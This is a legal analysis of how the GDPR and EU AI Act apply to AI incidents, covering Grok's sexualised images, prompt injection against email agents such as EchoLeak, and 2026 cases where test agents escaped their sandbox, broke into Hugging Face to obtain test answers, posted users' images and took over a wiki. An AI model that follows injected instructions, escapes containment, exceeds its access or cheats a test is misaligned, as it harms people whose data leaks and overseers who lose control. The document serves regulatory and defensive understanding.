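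Testers could check whether safeguards work by giving the system the same set of requests before and after each change, including requests in disguised wording, and recording how many produce a prohibited image. They would also have to count the harmless requests the system refuses, since a tool that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score. This would be better evidence than a description of a filter, which shows only that the filter exists, or the number of posts removed, which depends on how many people report them. A percentage fall also means little without the starting figure.

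The number of attempts to get past a filter matters as much as the filter's failure rate. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that Grok produced three million images in the eleven days of the scandal. If users made that many attempts and a filter stopped 99% of them, about 30,000 images would still get through. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, a user who rephrases a request 100 times has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. xAI's idea of limiting queries and banning accounts was sensible in principle, but as the assessment described it, the limit applied only to people who had not logged in.

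Dufresne's office relied on the companies' written answers and public sources, and reported no tests of its own. By contrast, Ofcom's *Transparency notice* (2023, since updated) announced that Ofcom researchers would examine X and Grok on X in February and March 2026, using Ofcom's own accounts and devices. Ofcom did not describe the results in its October update.

The law limits such testing. Ofcom notes that possessing an intimate image of a child is illegal even if the image is artificial. Since 6 February 2026 it has also been unlawful in the UK to create an intimate image of someone without their consent, or to request one. Researchers could use photographs of consenting adults. To test safeguards against images of children, they would have to check whether the system refuses a request while its image generator is switched off, or study the company's records of blocked and successful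 prompts. Either method needs the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

An authority would then have to decide how low the failure rate must be. The Commissioner wanted safeguards "sufficient to prevent" sexualised deepfakes but set no figure. He also inferred from the reported millions of images that the original safeguards were insufficient. That inference is sound at such a scale, but would be weak if a regulator found only a handful of images a year later. After the CJEU's ruling in the Bulgarian case, European authorities would also have to consider what was feasible. xAI introduced its main block within eleven days of learning of the problem, which suggests that it could have done so before launching the "Edit Image" button.

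The audits that X and xAI have accepted could provide the first detailed figures on how often Grok's safeguards fail. The companies have promised to give the audits to the Commissioner, but neither they nor the Commissioner has committed to publishing them.

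## AI agents with access to private messages

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to pursue a goal in several steps, with tools for tasks such as searching files or sending email. Grok made its sexualised images at users' request, but an agent connected to a mailbox can do harm that its user never asked for, because anyone who knows the address can send it text. If a stranger's message causes the agent to send out its user's correspondence, that is an unauthorised disclosure of personal data, and so a breach under the GDPR. Because the failure is in the model's behaviour, the security duty applies to that behaviour directly.

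### How a message becomes an instruction

An ordinary email program displays a message but does not carry out instructions written in it. A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's request and the message as one sequence of text, and nothing in that sequence reliably marks which parts it should act on. Krebs on Security (2026) describes agents as "blurring the lines between data and code".

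Attackers exploit this through prompt injection. The person using the agent can type the manipulative text (direct injection), or somebody can hide it in a file, web page or email that the agent processes later (indirect injection). Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, describes several variants in *Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026). An attacker might write instructions in an email in white text on a white background, which the employee doesn't notice but the agent processes when it summarises the message. The employee need not click on anything. Other instructions take effect only when a later condition is met, or put false information into the agent's long-term memory, where it can distort other tasks.

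Prompt injection has no recognised repair comparable to patching a faulty server or replacing a stolen password, because the agent uses permissions it really has and follows instructions, as its makers intended. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* likewise notes that several of the threats on the Spanish list need no technical vulnerability.

The AEPD also lists misalignment, meaning that an agent pursues goals that diverge from those of its user, the organisation or the law. One of its examples is an agent that discloses sensitive information to third parties. The AEPD classes misalignment as a risk of authorised processing, since it can happen without an attacker. It therefore treats a central concern of AI safety research as something a controller has to manage.

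### EchoLeak

In June 2025, researchers at Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a customer's emails, files and chats. An attacker could send an employee an ordinary-looking email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents, follow the instructions and send some of the internal material to the attacker through a link that loaded automatically. The researchers got past Microsoft's filter for such messages.

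Microsoft rated the flaw critical, registered it as CVE-2025-32711 and fixed it on its own servers. It said no customers had been affected. No data protection authority is known to have acted over EchoLeak or to have issued a decision about prompt injection in any product.

Data protection authorities probably said nothing about EchoLeak because it had no victims, so nobody had a breach to report. But they can enforce Article 32 without waiting for a breach. An authority could have asked Microsoft how it had tested the filter, and why Copilot could combine a stranger's email with internal files and then contact an outside server.

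Microsoft could have argued that the attack was new. South Korea's data protection authority accepted much the same argument about the ChatGPT bug of 2023. The argument becomes weaker with every published case, and a company that launches an email agent now can hardly claim it had no warning. The AEPD's document describes attacks very like EchoLeak, and the ICO has named indirect prompt injection in a blog post on cyber threats, according to Digital Watch's *ICO warns organisations about growing AI cyber threats*.

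### A worked example

Suppose an employer gives 2,000 staff an agent that reads their incoming mail, searches their mailboxes for anything relevant and replies automatically. Each mailbox receives five hostile messages a month, and the vendor's filter stops 99% of them. These figures are invented.

- Hostile messages: 2,000 × 5 = 10,000 a month.
- Messages that get past the filter: 10,000 × 1% = 100 a month.

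If the filter stops 99% of hostile messages and every message that gets through succeeds, an employee who receives 60 hostile messages a year has about a 45% chance (1 − 0.99^60) that at least one succeeds. To bring the whole company below one success a year, the filter would have to stop about 99.9992% of hostile messages.

Article 32(1) requires the employer to take several factors into account, the first of which is the state of the art. No known filter stops every prompt injection, so an authority could not fault the employer for lacking one that does. But the employer can keep logs, limit what the agent may do and ask staff to approve its actions, all of which are ordinary security practice. An authority should therefore judge the filter and these other measures together.

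The next factors are the nature, scope, context and purposes of the processing. Mailboxes contain sick notes, salary details and complaints, many of them about people who do not know that an agent is involved. The purpose, saving staff time on routine replies, is legitimate but not urgent.

The harm a disclosure could do depends on the mailbox. A disclosure from human resources could expose an employee's illness, while one from the staff who book meeting rooms might reveal little. Disclosure is almost certain, and the employer can work that out before launch. If the employer launched the agent anyway, an authority could easily show negligence.

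Cost is the remaining factor. If the agent sends 20 replies a day for each of 2,000 employees, and approving one takes five seconds, the staff together spend about 56 hours a day on approvals, or the working time of seven people. If only a tenth of the replies go outside the company and the employer requires approval only for those, the total falls below six hours.

The table compares measures that the employer might add, each taken separately.

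| Measure | Effect on the 100 monthly successes | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A filter that stops 99.9% | 10 remain | May block more harmless messages |
| Staff approve each reply and catch 80% of the bad ones | 20 remain | Staff time, and attention that fades |
| The agent can read only the conversation it is answering | All 100 remain, but the agent has little to disclose | It cannot look up answers elsewhere in the mailbox |
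| Logging of what the agent reads and sends | All 100 remain, but the employer can find them | The logs are a new store of personal data |
| No agent | None | No time saved |

An employer relying on the filter alone would be accepting 100 unauthorised disclosures a month. That would be hard to call appropriate under the CJEU's test, which is based on a measure's practical effect. Narrower permissions help most, because they limit the damage even when the model fails. Approval also helps, but someone who approves replies every few minutes will soon stop reading them closely.

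Logging does not prevent breaches by itself, but the breach rules depend on it, because an employer without logs might never learn that it had anything to report. The security duty partly addresses this problem by requiring monitoring, as Free's case showed. An employer that detected every successful attack and reported each one separately would file 1,200 notifications a year, nearly a fifth of the number the Irish authority received from all organisations in 2025.

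### When the answer is not to deploy

If no affordable combination of measures makes the agent secure enough, the employer has to reduce the risk another way, which may mean giving up automatic replies or the agent altogether. The British regulator, the ICO, takes a similar view of responsibility in *Data protection and privacy risks*, a chapter of its report on agents. It concedes that developers and deployers lack full control over how these systems behave, but says they still control whether to deploy them and how much risk to tolerate.

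People leak data too, often by sending correspondence to the wrong person, and an agent that checked addresses might prevent some of those mistakes. A fair comparison therefore counts all disclosures with the agent and all those without it. The AEPD warns that rejecting agents irrationally can do harm, as can accepting them uncritically. But in the invented example, the agent would have to prevent about 100 human mistakes a month to offset the disclosures it caused, and an attacker who has chosen what to steal is usually more dangerous than a stranger who receives one misdirected letter.

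### The Spanish rule of two

The AEPD published its document on 18 February 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *AEPD publishes guidance on Agentic Artificial Intelligence from a data protection perspective* (2026). It contains the most specific test that any authority has proposed for agents. The AEPD calls it the "Rule of 2" and traces it to a rule for browser security from 2021, which Meta and others later adapted. An agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

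1. it processes material that nobody has checked;
2. it has access to sensitive information;
3. it acts automatically.

The AEPD gives the example of an agent that answers email automatically. If the agent reads mail from anyone, has unrestricted access to sensitive information and can act without supervision, it has all three properties, and the AEPD says such a configuration "should not be allowed". The agent in the worked example fails this test however good its filter is.

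Under the rule, the designer of an email agent can usually remove only automatic action, because incoming mail is unchecked and a mailbox nearly always contains personal data. A person must therefore supervise anything the agent does that has an effect inside or outside the organisation. The AEPD also counts changes to the agent's long-term memory as actions. A strict reading would rule out even an agent that reads only one conversation and replies by itself, since that conversation also contains somebody's personal data.

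The AEPD treats the rule as a minimum and adds many other measures. One is to divide the work so that each step uses only the data it needs. For example, an agent that checks a reply for grammar does not need the recipient's name, and one that sends the reply needs the name but has no reason to analyse the text. Another is an automatic cut-off for agents that start opening records in bulk. The AEPD also wants human approval before irreversible actions, including sending a message.

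According to the AEPD, a human reviewer needs authority to overrule the agent, relevant training, and enough information and time for each decision. The AEPD lists the temptation to blame the reviewer for failures caused by poor design as a separate threat. The five seconds per message in the worked example would probably not meet the AEPD's requirements for review.

Testing is harder. The AEPD recommends rerunning a fixed set of test cases with known correct results after every change. It also acknowledges that the same input can lead an agent to take very different sequences of actions over time, which makes checks before launch less reliable. To claim that it meets Article 32's requirement of regular testing, an employer would therefore have to run each test many times and keep monitoring the agent in use.

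The rule of two is guidance, and courts and other countries' authorities do not have to follow it. The AEPD also says that it did not aim to judge whether any particular use complies. But the document makes it easier to show what a careful controller would have known in 2026, which is relevant to assessing both the state of the art and negligence.

### Other guidance on agents

The ICO set out its views on agentic AI in January 2026 in its Tech Futures series. According to Inside Privacy's *ICO Shares Early Views on Agentic AI Data Protection*, the report is explicitly not intended as "guidance". In it, the ICO confirms that the security principle covers any personal information an agent processes, and lists ways to attack an agent, such as distorting its goals or poisoning its memory. The ICO also says organisations should not give an agent access to information merely because it might be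 useful later. It does not identify any configuration as unacceptable.

The ICO doubts whether organisations will be able to monitor a growing number of agents, and suggests they may need to use other agents as supervisors. That could help, though a supervising agent that reads the same hostile messages may be open to the same manipulation. In May, the ICO (2026) promised dedicated guidance on agents as part of its work for 2026/27. Until that guidance appears, British companies have the ICO's analysis but no clear statement of what the ICO requires.

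The Dutch data protection authority warned on 12 February 2026 of serious security risks in agents such as OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer. People had adopted OpenClaw rapidly since its release in November 2025, according to Krebs on Security. The Spanish AEPD's document came six days after the warning and largely left out such products because it did not cover agents that people use at home.

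Singapore released a framework for AI agents in January 2026. As Freshfields describes it, organisations should choose suitable tasks, limit the agent's tools, test agents before release and monitor them afterwards. The AEPD refers its readers to the framework. Its measures overlap a good deal with the AEPD's, which suggests that regulators broadly agree on what careful use looks like, though no authority has yet enforced it.

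### Ireland's commitments and Grok Bot

Ireland's Data Protection Commission expects more cases involving agents, according to Woollacott. In its statement of 4 December 2026, the Commission said that an agent with access to email and direct messages could reach some of the most private data about a person, on an unprecedented scale. It was also concerned about the other people in those conversations, who are unlikely to know that an agent is processing what they wrote.

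Several companies had planned to train their AI models on private messages obtained through agents or similar tools. After what the DPC called extensive engagement, they committed not to. The DPC considers such training a serious intrusion and contrary to the GDPR. Several companies also made commitments about special category data, such as health information, but the DPC is still in talks on that subject.

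One dispute had already become public. In November the DPC asked X to stop training AI models on information that its agent, Grok Bot, had gathered about third parties. X had already used such material but confirmed that it had suspended the practice, according to EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. Gerke, in *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training*, also describes the restriction as temporary. It is unclear what will happen to any model already trained on the material, or whether X is among the unnamed companies that gave the DPC commitments.

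These commitments have some security value, because a model that has never trained on private messages cannot memorise them and repeat them to strangers. But they would not stop an agent from forwarding a mailbox to an attacker, or a company from selling the automatic email agent that the AEPD says nobody should allow. The DPC said that the issues in its statement were specific to training, and that it would continue to assess other problems with agents together with the other European authorities.

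The DPC's commitments are nevertheless firmer in one respect. They come from companies whose identities are known, at least to the regulator, and the DPC has threatened further action if the companies break them. The Spanish document describes what agents do in much more detail, but no company has made the AEPD any commitments based on it.

### Who carries the duty

In the worked example, three companies affect the outcome. The employer buys the agent from a software vendor, which uses a language model made by another company.

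| Party | What it can change | Usual position under the GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Employer | Which mailboxes the agent can open, what it may do and who approves its actions | Controller |
| Software vendor | The filter, the tools, the logs and the default settings | Processor |
| Model maker | How well the model resists hidden instructions | Processor if it receives the messages; otherwise usually neither |

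The model maker's security duty depends on where the model runs. If the vendor sends each message to the model maker's servers, the model maker handles personal data and must secure it under Article 32 of the GDPR. If the vendor runs a copy of the model on its own servers, the model maker never receives the messages and has no duty to secure them, even though it may be the only party that can make the model itself more resistant to attack. The GDPR's preamble encourages product makers to take data protection into account but does not oblige them to.

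The employer has the main responsibility because it chose to use the agent. Under Article 28 it may use only processors that offer sufficient guarantees. The AEPD expects it to document where the data goes and what role each outside company has. Depending on the impact on people, the employer should also gather evidence beyond the paperwork, for example by running tests and studying incidents reported by other organisations.

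A large bank could do that, but a dental practice with six staff could not. It would have to trust the vendor, much as Foodinho depended on its parent company to repair the algorithm that assigned orders. Only Microsoft could repair EchoLeak, because the fault was on its servers. The ICO recognises that members of the public are unlikely to have the skills to govern an agent without help. It says suppliers should have good governance in place before they sell a system and make sure it suits their customers and their tasks.

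Article 32 binds processors as well as controllers, so after a successful prompt injection an authority could fine both the employer, for giving the agent too much access, and the vendor, for a weak filter or risky default settings. A person whose messages leaked could claim their full loss from either company under Article 82, unless that company proved it was in no way responsible. Each company would still have an incentive to blame the other, and their contract would probably decide who finally paid.

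A vendor that trains its next model on the messages becomes a controller for that use. The DPC's commitments deal with this situation.

The gap is larger for private use, because the GDPR does not apply to purely personal or household activities. Someone who connects an agent to their own mailbox to manage family correspondence usually has no duties under it, though a company that runs the agent for them still does. If the user runs an open-source agent such as OpenClaw on their own computer, the developers may never receive the messages. If that agent relies on a remote model, the company running the model must protect what it receives, but it controls neither the agent's permissions nor what the user connects to it. If the model also runs on the user's computer, there may be nobody with a security duty under the GDPR, and so no company for a friend to complain about if an attacker obtains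 their messages through the agent.

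## The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Unlike an email agent that leaks a mailbox it was given access to, these agents broke into computers that Hugging Face had not given them access to.

According to OpenAI (2026), the test measured how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. The company had switched off some safeguards for the test and confined the models to an environment with almost no outside connection. The models got out to the internet and then into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained answers to the test. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later OpenAI said they were its own.

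It is unclear how much personal data the agents reached. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company was still checking whether customers' or partners' data was affected. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026) lists five customer datasets, internal credentials, one database and some source code repositories. The customer datasets appeared to be related to test material, so they may have held no personal data, but Dubach treats them as only the customer content identified so far.

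A credential is personal data if it belongs to an identifiable person, such as a named engineer. OpenAI also found that its models had entered four accounts on four other services, and some of those accounts may belong to individuals. Modal Labs, another technology company, also reported access by OpenAI's agent, according to Fortune (2026). So the agents probably reached some personal data, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face appears to have reported a leak of Hugging Face users' details.

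### What Hugging Face had to do

*When an AI agent escapes the sandbox* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, concludes that the GDPR's definition of a personal data breach has never required a human attacker, so the breached organisation has the same duties whether a person or an AI agent broke in.

Hugging Face is based in the United States but offers its platform to people in the EU, so the GDPR covers their data. If the agents reached any of it and Hugging Face had to notify an authority, it had 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to do so, even if its investigation was unfinished, and could supply missing facts later. Hugging Face was probably a processor for the customer datasets. If those datasets contained personal data, Article 33(2) required it to tell the five customers without undue delay, and each customer then had to decide whether to notify its own authority.

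Hugging Face said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, and did not mention a data protection authority. *It's official, HuggingFace was hacked* (Gülen, 2024) reports that the company told both after a breach in 2024. The difference proves little, because Hugging Face may have notified an authority later or found that it had no duty to.

An authority could also examine Hugging Face's own security under Article 32. In January 2026 the CNIL fined France Travail, the French public employment service, €5 million for failing to secure job seekers' data. Hugging Face would have a better defence than most breached companies, because the agents relied partly on previously unknown flaws and the company's own monitoring detected the agents. The CJEU has also held that a successful attack does not by itself prove that security was inadequate. The weak point may be the speed of the response.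 The agents spread through several systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches someone within minutes on any day.

Investigating the breach also carried a data protection risk. Hugging Face used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions. It first tried commercial services, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. It then ran an open-weight model on its own servers, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials outside the company. HSF Kramer warns that using an outside model for such work may disclose the compromised data to another provider.

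### Was OpenAI a controller?

Article 4(7) defines the controller as whoever "determines the purposes and means" of processing. If Hugging Face's database held personal data, the agents processed it when they searched the database, and OpenAI would be a controller of that processing if it determined why and how it was done.

There is a good argument that OpenAI was the controller. It chose the test, set the goal, ran the models and decided which safeguards to leave off. An AI agent cannot be a controller, because it is neither a person nor a public body. If OpenAI was not the controller, nobody was responsible under the GDPR for what the agents did with the data, apart from Hugging Face, whose systems they had broken into. In *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), Clyde & Co expects legal responsibility to remain with the organisations that develop, deploy or control such systems. Canada's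 Privacy Commissioner similarly held the companies that built and hosted Grok accountable for its images.

The argument against treating OpenAI as a controller is that "determines" implies a decision, and OpenAI made no decision about Hugging Face's data. It wanted to measure its models in an environment it had closed to prevent contact with outsiders. HSF Kramer reports that OpenAI says it neither instructed the agents to act this way nor foresaw that they would. When an employee steals a customer list for private gain, the employee, not the employer, normally becomes the controller of the copy. The comparison is imperfect because the employee is a person whom an authority can pursue. An employer can also be liable in damages for an employee's wrongdoing that it knew nothing about, and no court has decided whether the same applies to an AI agent.

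On the wording alone, OpenAI has the better argument about the intrusion itself. The next company to run such a test will have a weaker one, because it will know that the test can lead to an intrusion. OpenAI's position is also weaker for any data its systems kept. Once it knew that its logs might contain Hugging Face's data, it had to decide whether to study, keep or delete the logs, and those are decisions about the purposes of processing.

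An authority would also have to show that the GDPR applied to the test. Article 3 covers processing in the context of an EU establishment's activities. OpenAI has an Irish company, but an internal test of hacking ability is not obviously part of that company's activities. The rule the Garante used against DeepSeek, which covers services offered to people in the EU, does not fit well either, because the test was not a service offered to them.

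### Was the test environment covered by the security duty?

If a test environment contains only programming puzzles, its operator processes no personal data there and so has no duty under Article 32 to confine the models, however dangerous they are. The measures the article lists protect information a company holds, and do not address the danger that the company's systems pose to data held by others.

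Article 32 leaves some room for a broader reading, because it refers to risks to "the rights and freedoms of natural persons" without limiting them to people whose data the company already holds. If OpenAI became a controller when its agents entered Hugging Face, an authority could ask whether OpenAI's containment was appropriate, since containment was the measure most likely to have prevented unlawful processing. But this reading depends on the argument that OpenAI was a controller, and it would impose the duty only after the containment had failed.

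If an authority did accept that OpenAI had a duty, it could cite OpenAI's own statement that the incident showed a need for stronger monitoring during internal testing. The law firm HSF Kramer expects future disputes to depend on the record of which safeguards were in place and why. It is less clear when OpenAI's own 72-hour notification period would have started. HSF Kramer says OpenAI learned of the problem only after Hugging Face's announcement, but OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally.

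### The images of ChatGPT users

The GDPR applies much more easily to an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 25 September 2026. Its agents had posted ChatGPT users' images on public hosting sites in 53 cases, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026). The users had agreed to let OpenAI train its models on their data. OpenAI had run the images through a filter meant to dissociate them from their owners. The agents shared the images through unlisted links, and most are now offline.

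OpenAI collected these images from its own users and decided what to use them for, so it is clearly their controller. If an image shows an identifiable person, posting it was an unauthorised disclosure, even if the user had agreed to its use in training. An authority could therefore ask under Article 32 why agents with access to users' images could also upload files to the internet.

OpenAI declined to say whether the images were AI-generated, whether they identified real people, or when the agents had posted them (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). Those facts would help determine whether OpenAI had to notify an authority, which for users in the EU would normally be Ireland's DPC.

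OpenAI cannot identify or directly warn the people concerned, according to Begeek's *Des images d'utilisateurs d'OpenAI publiées sans autorisation* (2026). The filter that protected users while the images were inside the company also made it impossible to warn them individually about the leak. Article 34(3) allows a public announcement instead if contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort. OpenAI made one, but users could not tell from it whether their own pictures had been posted. A photograph without a name attached may still show a recognisable face, so the filter did not necessarily make the images anonymous.

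### Why no data protection authority has opened a case

There is no sign that any data protection authority has opened a case over the Hugging Face break-in, the images or the other agent incidents of 2026. Two of these also concerned access to other people's systems:

- In May, thousands of OpenAI agents took over DSEwiki, a German-language site for programmers that anyone can edit. They left about 18,000 messages there, according to AFP's *EU Probing OpenAI Agents' Takeover of German Site* (2026).
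- An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing.

OpenAI disclosed dozens of further incidents involving third parties on the same day as the image leak, according to *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents* (Mills, 2026). In some of them, agents read US Census data and reposted data from the Securities and Exchange Commission, according to *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026).

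An authority may be investigating without having announced it. Organisations notified the CNIL of 6,167 breaches in 2025, half of them involving hacking, according to its *Annual report*, and most notifications never lead to a public case. Investigations are also slow. The CNIL fined Free about 15 months after the attack on its systems.

The incidents themselves explain more. The takeover of a wiki is mainly a problem of damage and disruption, and so far there is little evidence that the agents took much personal data from Hugging Face. Hugging Face, which detected the intrusion and made it public, would be the company most exposed under the GDPR, and punishing it would do little to stop OpenAI's next test from going wrong. These reasons do not apply to the images, which came from OpenAI's own users. The Data Protection Commission's statement on AI agents, published ten weeks after that disclosure,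 did not mention the images or the break-ins.

Other kinds of regulator moved faster. Alabama opened an investigation in August under its consumer protection law and demanded internal documents on OpenAI's security protocols and supervision of staff, according to *L'Alabama ouvre une enquête sur le piratage d'Hugging Face*. Under consumer law, the state does not have to show that anyone's personal data was involved.

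### The AI Office's questions

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, took up the incidents. The Commission had received OpenAI's report on the German website by early September, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests for information because it considered the documents they had supplied voluntarily insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which draws on a Euronews report.

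The AI Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. A data protection authority would struggle to ask this under Article 32 of the GDPR, which applies only if the test involved personal data, whereas the AI Act's duties concern the model itself.

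Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open in December 2026 or slip to January. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission had asked whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. The Commission's spokesperson would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

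### The research exemption

Lawyers dispute whether the AI Act covers these incidents, because they happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on AI models "prior to their being placed on the market or put into service". The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research before they reach the market. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face fits the exemption well, because it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release.

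OpenAI described only the prototype as "pre-release", which suggests that the other named model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already on the market. If so, Article 2(8) would not cover a test of it, even one OpenAI ran internally. The Commission can also point to Article 55, which requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce risks that may arise from "development" as well as use. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

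The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions". The agents acted on real systems, but OpenAI had planned a closed test, and the Act's definition of real-world testing describes a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. The Commission would have a stronger case based on the released model than on the accident.

The AI Act's exemption for research and testing before release does not limit the GDPR. Article 2(8) requires these activities to comply with other EU law, and the GDPR has no general exemption for them. If an unreleased model publishes users' photographs during a test, the DPC can investigate even if the AI Office cannot.

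## The EU AI Act beside the GDPR

A data protection authority can examine how an AI system behaves only if personal data is involved. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, has no such requirement, and its duties depend mainly on a system's purpose or a model's capability. In *EU AI Act*, Fazlioglu (2026) describes the Act as a product safety law with some concern for individual rights, whereas the GDPR directly protects a fundamental right.

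The Act binds providers, who develop AI systems or models and put them on the market, and deployers, who use them in their work. It bans a few practices and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants, mark exams or assess asylum claims. Separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as the language models behind chatbots. For most other systems, providers and deployers have few duties beyond telling people that they are dealing with AI. Article 2(7) leaves the GDPR in force, so a company may have to comply with both laws for the same product.

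### The duties compared

Article 15 sets out the Act's main duty on how a high-risk system performs. Providers must design these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently afterwards, according to the European Commission's online edition of the Act. They must take technical and organisational measures against errors and faults. The system must also resist outsiders who try to alter its use, outputs or performance, for example by corrupting the training data or feeding the model inputs designed to make it fail.

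A prompt injection matters under Article 32 of the GDPR if it puts personal data at risk, and under Article 15 of the AI Act if it changes what the system does. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks addressed by the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, while the GDPR has no comparable provision.

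Article 15 sets no minimum accuracy, but it requires the instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and how the provider measured it. The Garante required less of Foodinho, which had to verify its algorithms' results but did not have to publish any figures. A provider could still declare a poor result and leave the buyer to decide whether it is good enough. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, identify legal shortcomings in both Article 15 and Article 55, which covers the most capable general-purpose models. Technical standards should eventually define "appropriate" more precisely, but they are late.

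Article 26(1) of the AI Act uses the GDPR's phrase, requiring deployers to take "appropriate technical and organisational measures" to ensure that they use a high-risk system according to the provider's instructions, as the European Commission's *Article 26* sets out. An authority enforcing it checks whether a company followed those instructions, whereas an authority enforcing Article 32 of the GDPR checks whether a company's measures suit the risk to people. An employer that carefully followed bad instructions could therefore satisfy Article 26(1) and still breach the GDPR.

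Other parts of Article 26 reduce this problem. Deployers must assign trained people with the authority to oversee the system. They must also monitor how it works and suspend it if following the instructions may put people's health, safety or rights at risk. When they write a GDPR impact assessment, they must use the provider's information about the system. They must keep the system's logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise.

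Article 55 applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that significantly affects the EU market, through the models' reach or their effects on matters such as public health, security or fundamental rights. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Providers must evaluate these models, including by attacking them, and reduce the systemic risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and secure the model and the computers that hold it, according to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

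The memorisation tests described by the EDPB and the CNIL check only for personal data. Under Article 55, a provider must also look for behaviour such as helping someone make a weapon, but the article is poorly suited to harm to one person. If a chatbot falsely accuses someone of a crime, the damage to that person may be severe without being systemic, and the GDPR's accuracy principle is the better tool.

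Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, and infringements of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Providers normally have 15 days to report after becoming aware of an incident, according to the European Commission's *Article 73*, but only 10 days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

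Market surveillance authorities, national bodies that check products already on sale, enforce the AI Act in most cases. The table compares the Act's main duties with those under the GDPR.

| Duty | Who must comply | Trigger | What they must test or check | Enforcer | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 32 | Controllers and processors | Processing personal data | Whether security measures work | Data protection authority | €10 million or 2% of turnover |
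| AI Act, Article 15 | Providers of high-risk systems | Putting the system on the market or into service | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Using the system | How it performs in use | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | €15 million or 3% |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | The model's capabilities or reach | The model's behaviour, including under attack | AI Office, for the Commission | €15 million or 3% |
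| GDPR, Article 33 | Controllers | A personal data breach that may put people at risk | Its likely consequences | Data protection authority | €10 million or 2% |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | A serious incident | Its risks, and how to correct the system | Market surveillance authority or AI Office | Set by national law, or €15 million or 3% if the AI Office acts |

For a large company, the maximum under either law is the higher of the two figures. For small and medium-sized companies, the AI Act uses the lower one, and the July amendments extended this to somewhat larger firms for most infringements. The GDPR has no such rule. A software vendor with a turnover of €20 million therefore faces a maximum fine of €600,000 for breaching Article 15 of the AI Act and €10 million for breaching Article 32 of the GDPR.

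### What applies in December 2026

Of the four AI Act duties in the table, only the one in Article 55 appears to have any practical effect yet. The July amendments postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up their authorities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models, including Article 55 |
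| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI tools that undress people |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses the Act lists, such as hiring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Article 73, which covers incident reports, is not in the postponed chapter. But it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that define them do not apply until December 2027, so in practice companies probably have nothing to report under it yet. The European Commission was due to publish guidance on these reports by 2 August 2025 but published only a draft, *AI Act* (2025), on 26 September.

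Article 55 is in force. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the amendments did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission could not impose fines until a year after those duties began, according to another law firm, CMS. It can now demand documents, evaluate a model and fine its provider. These powers allowed the AI Office to send OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about their agents this autumn.

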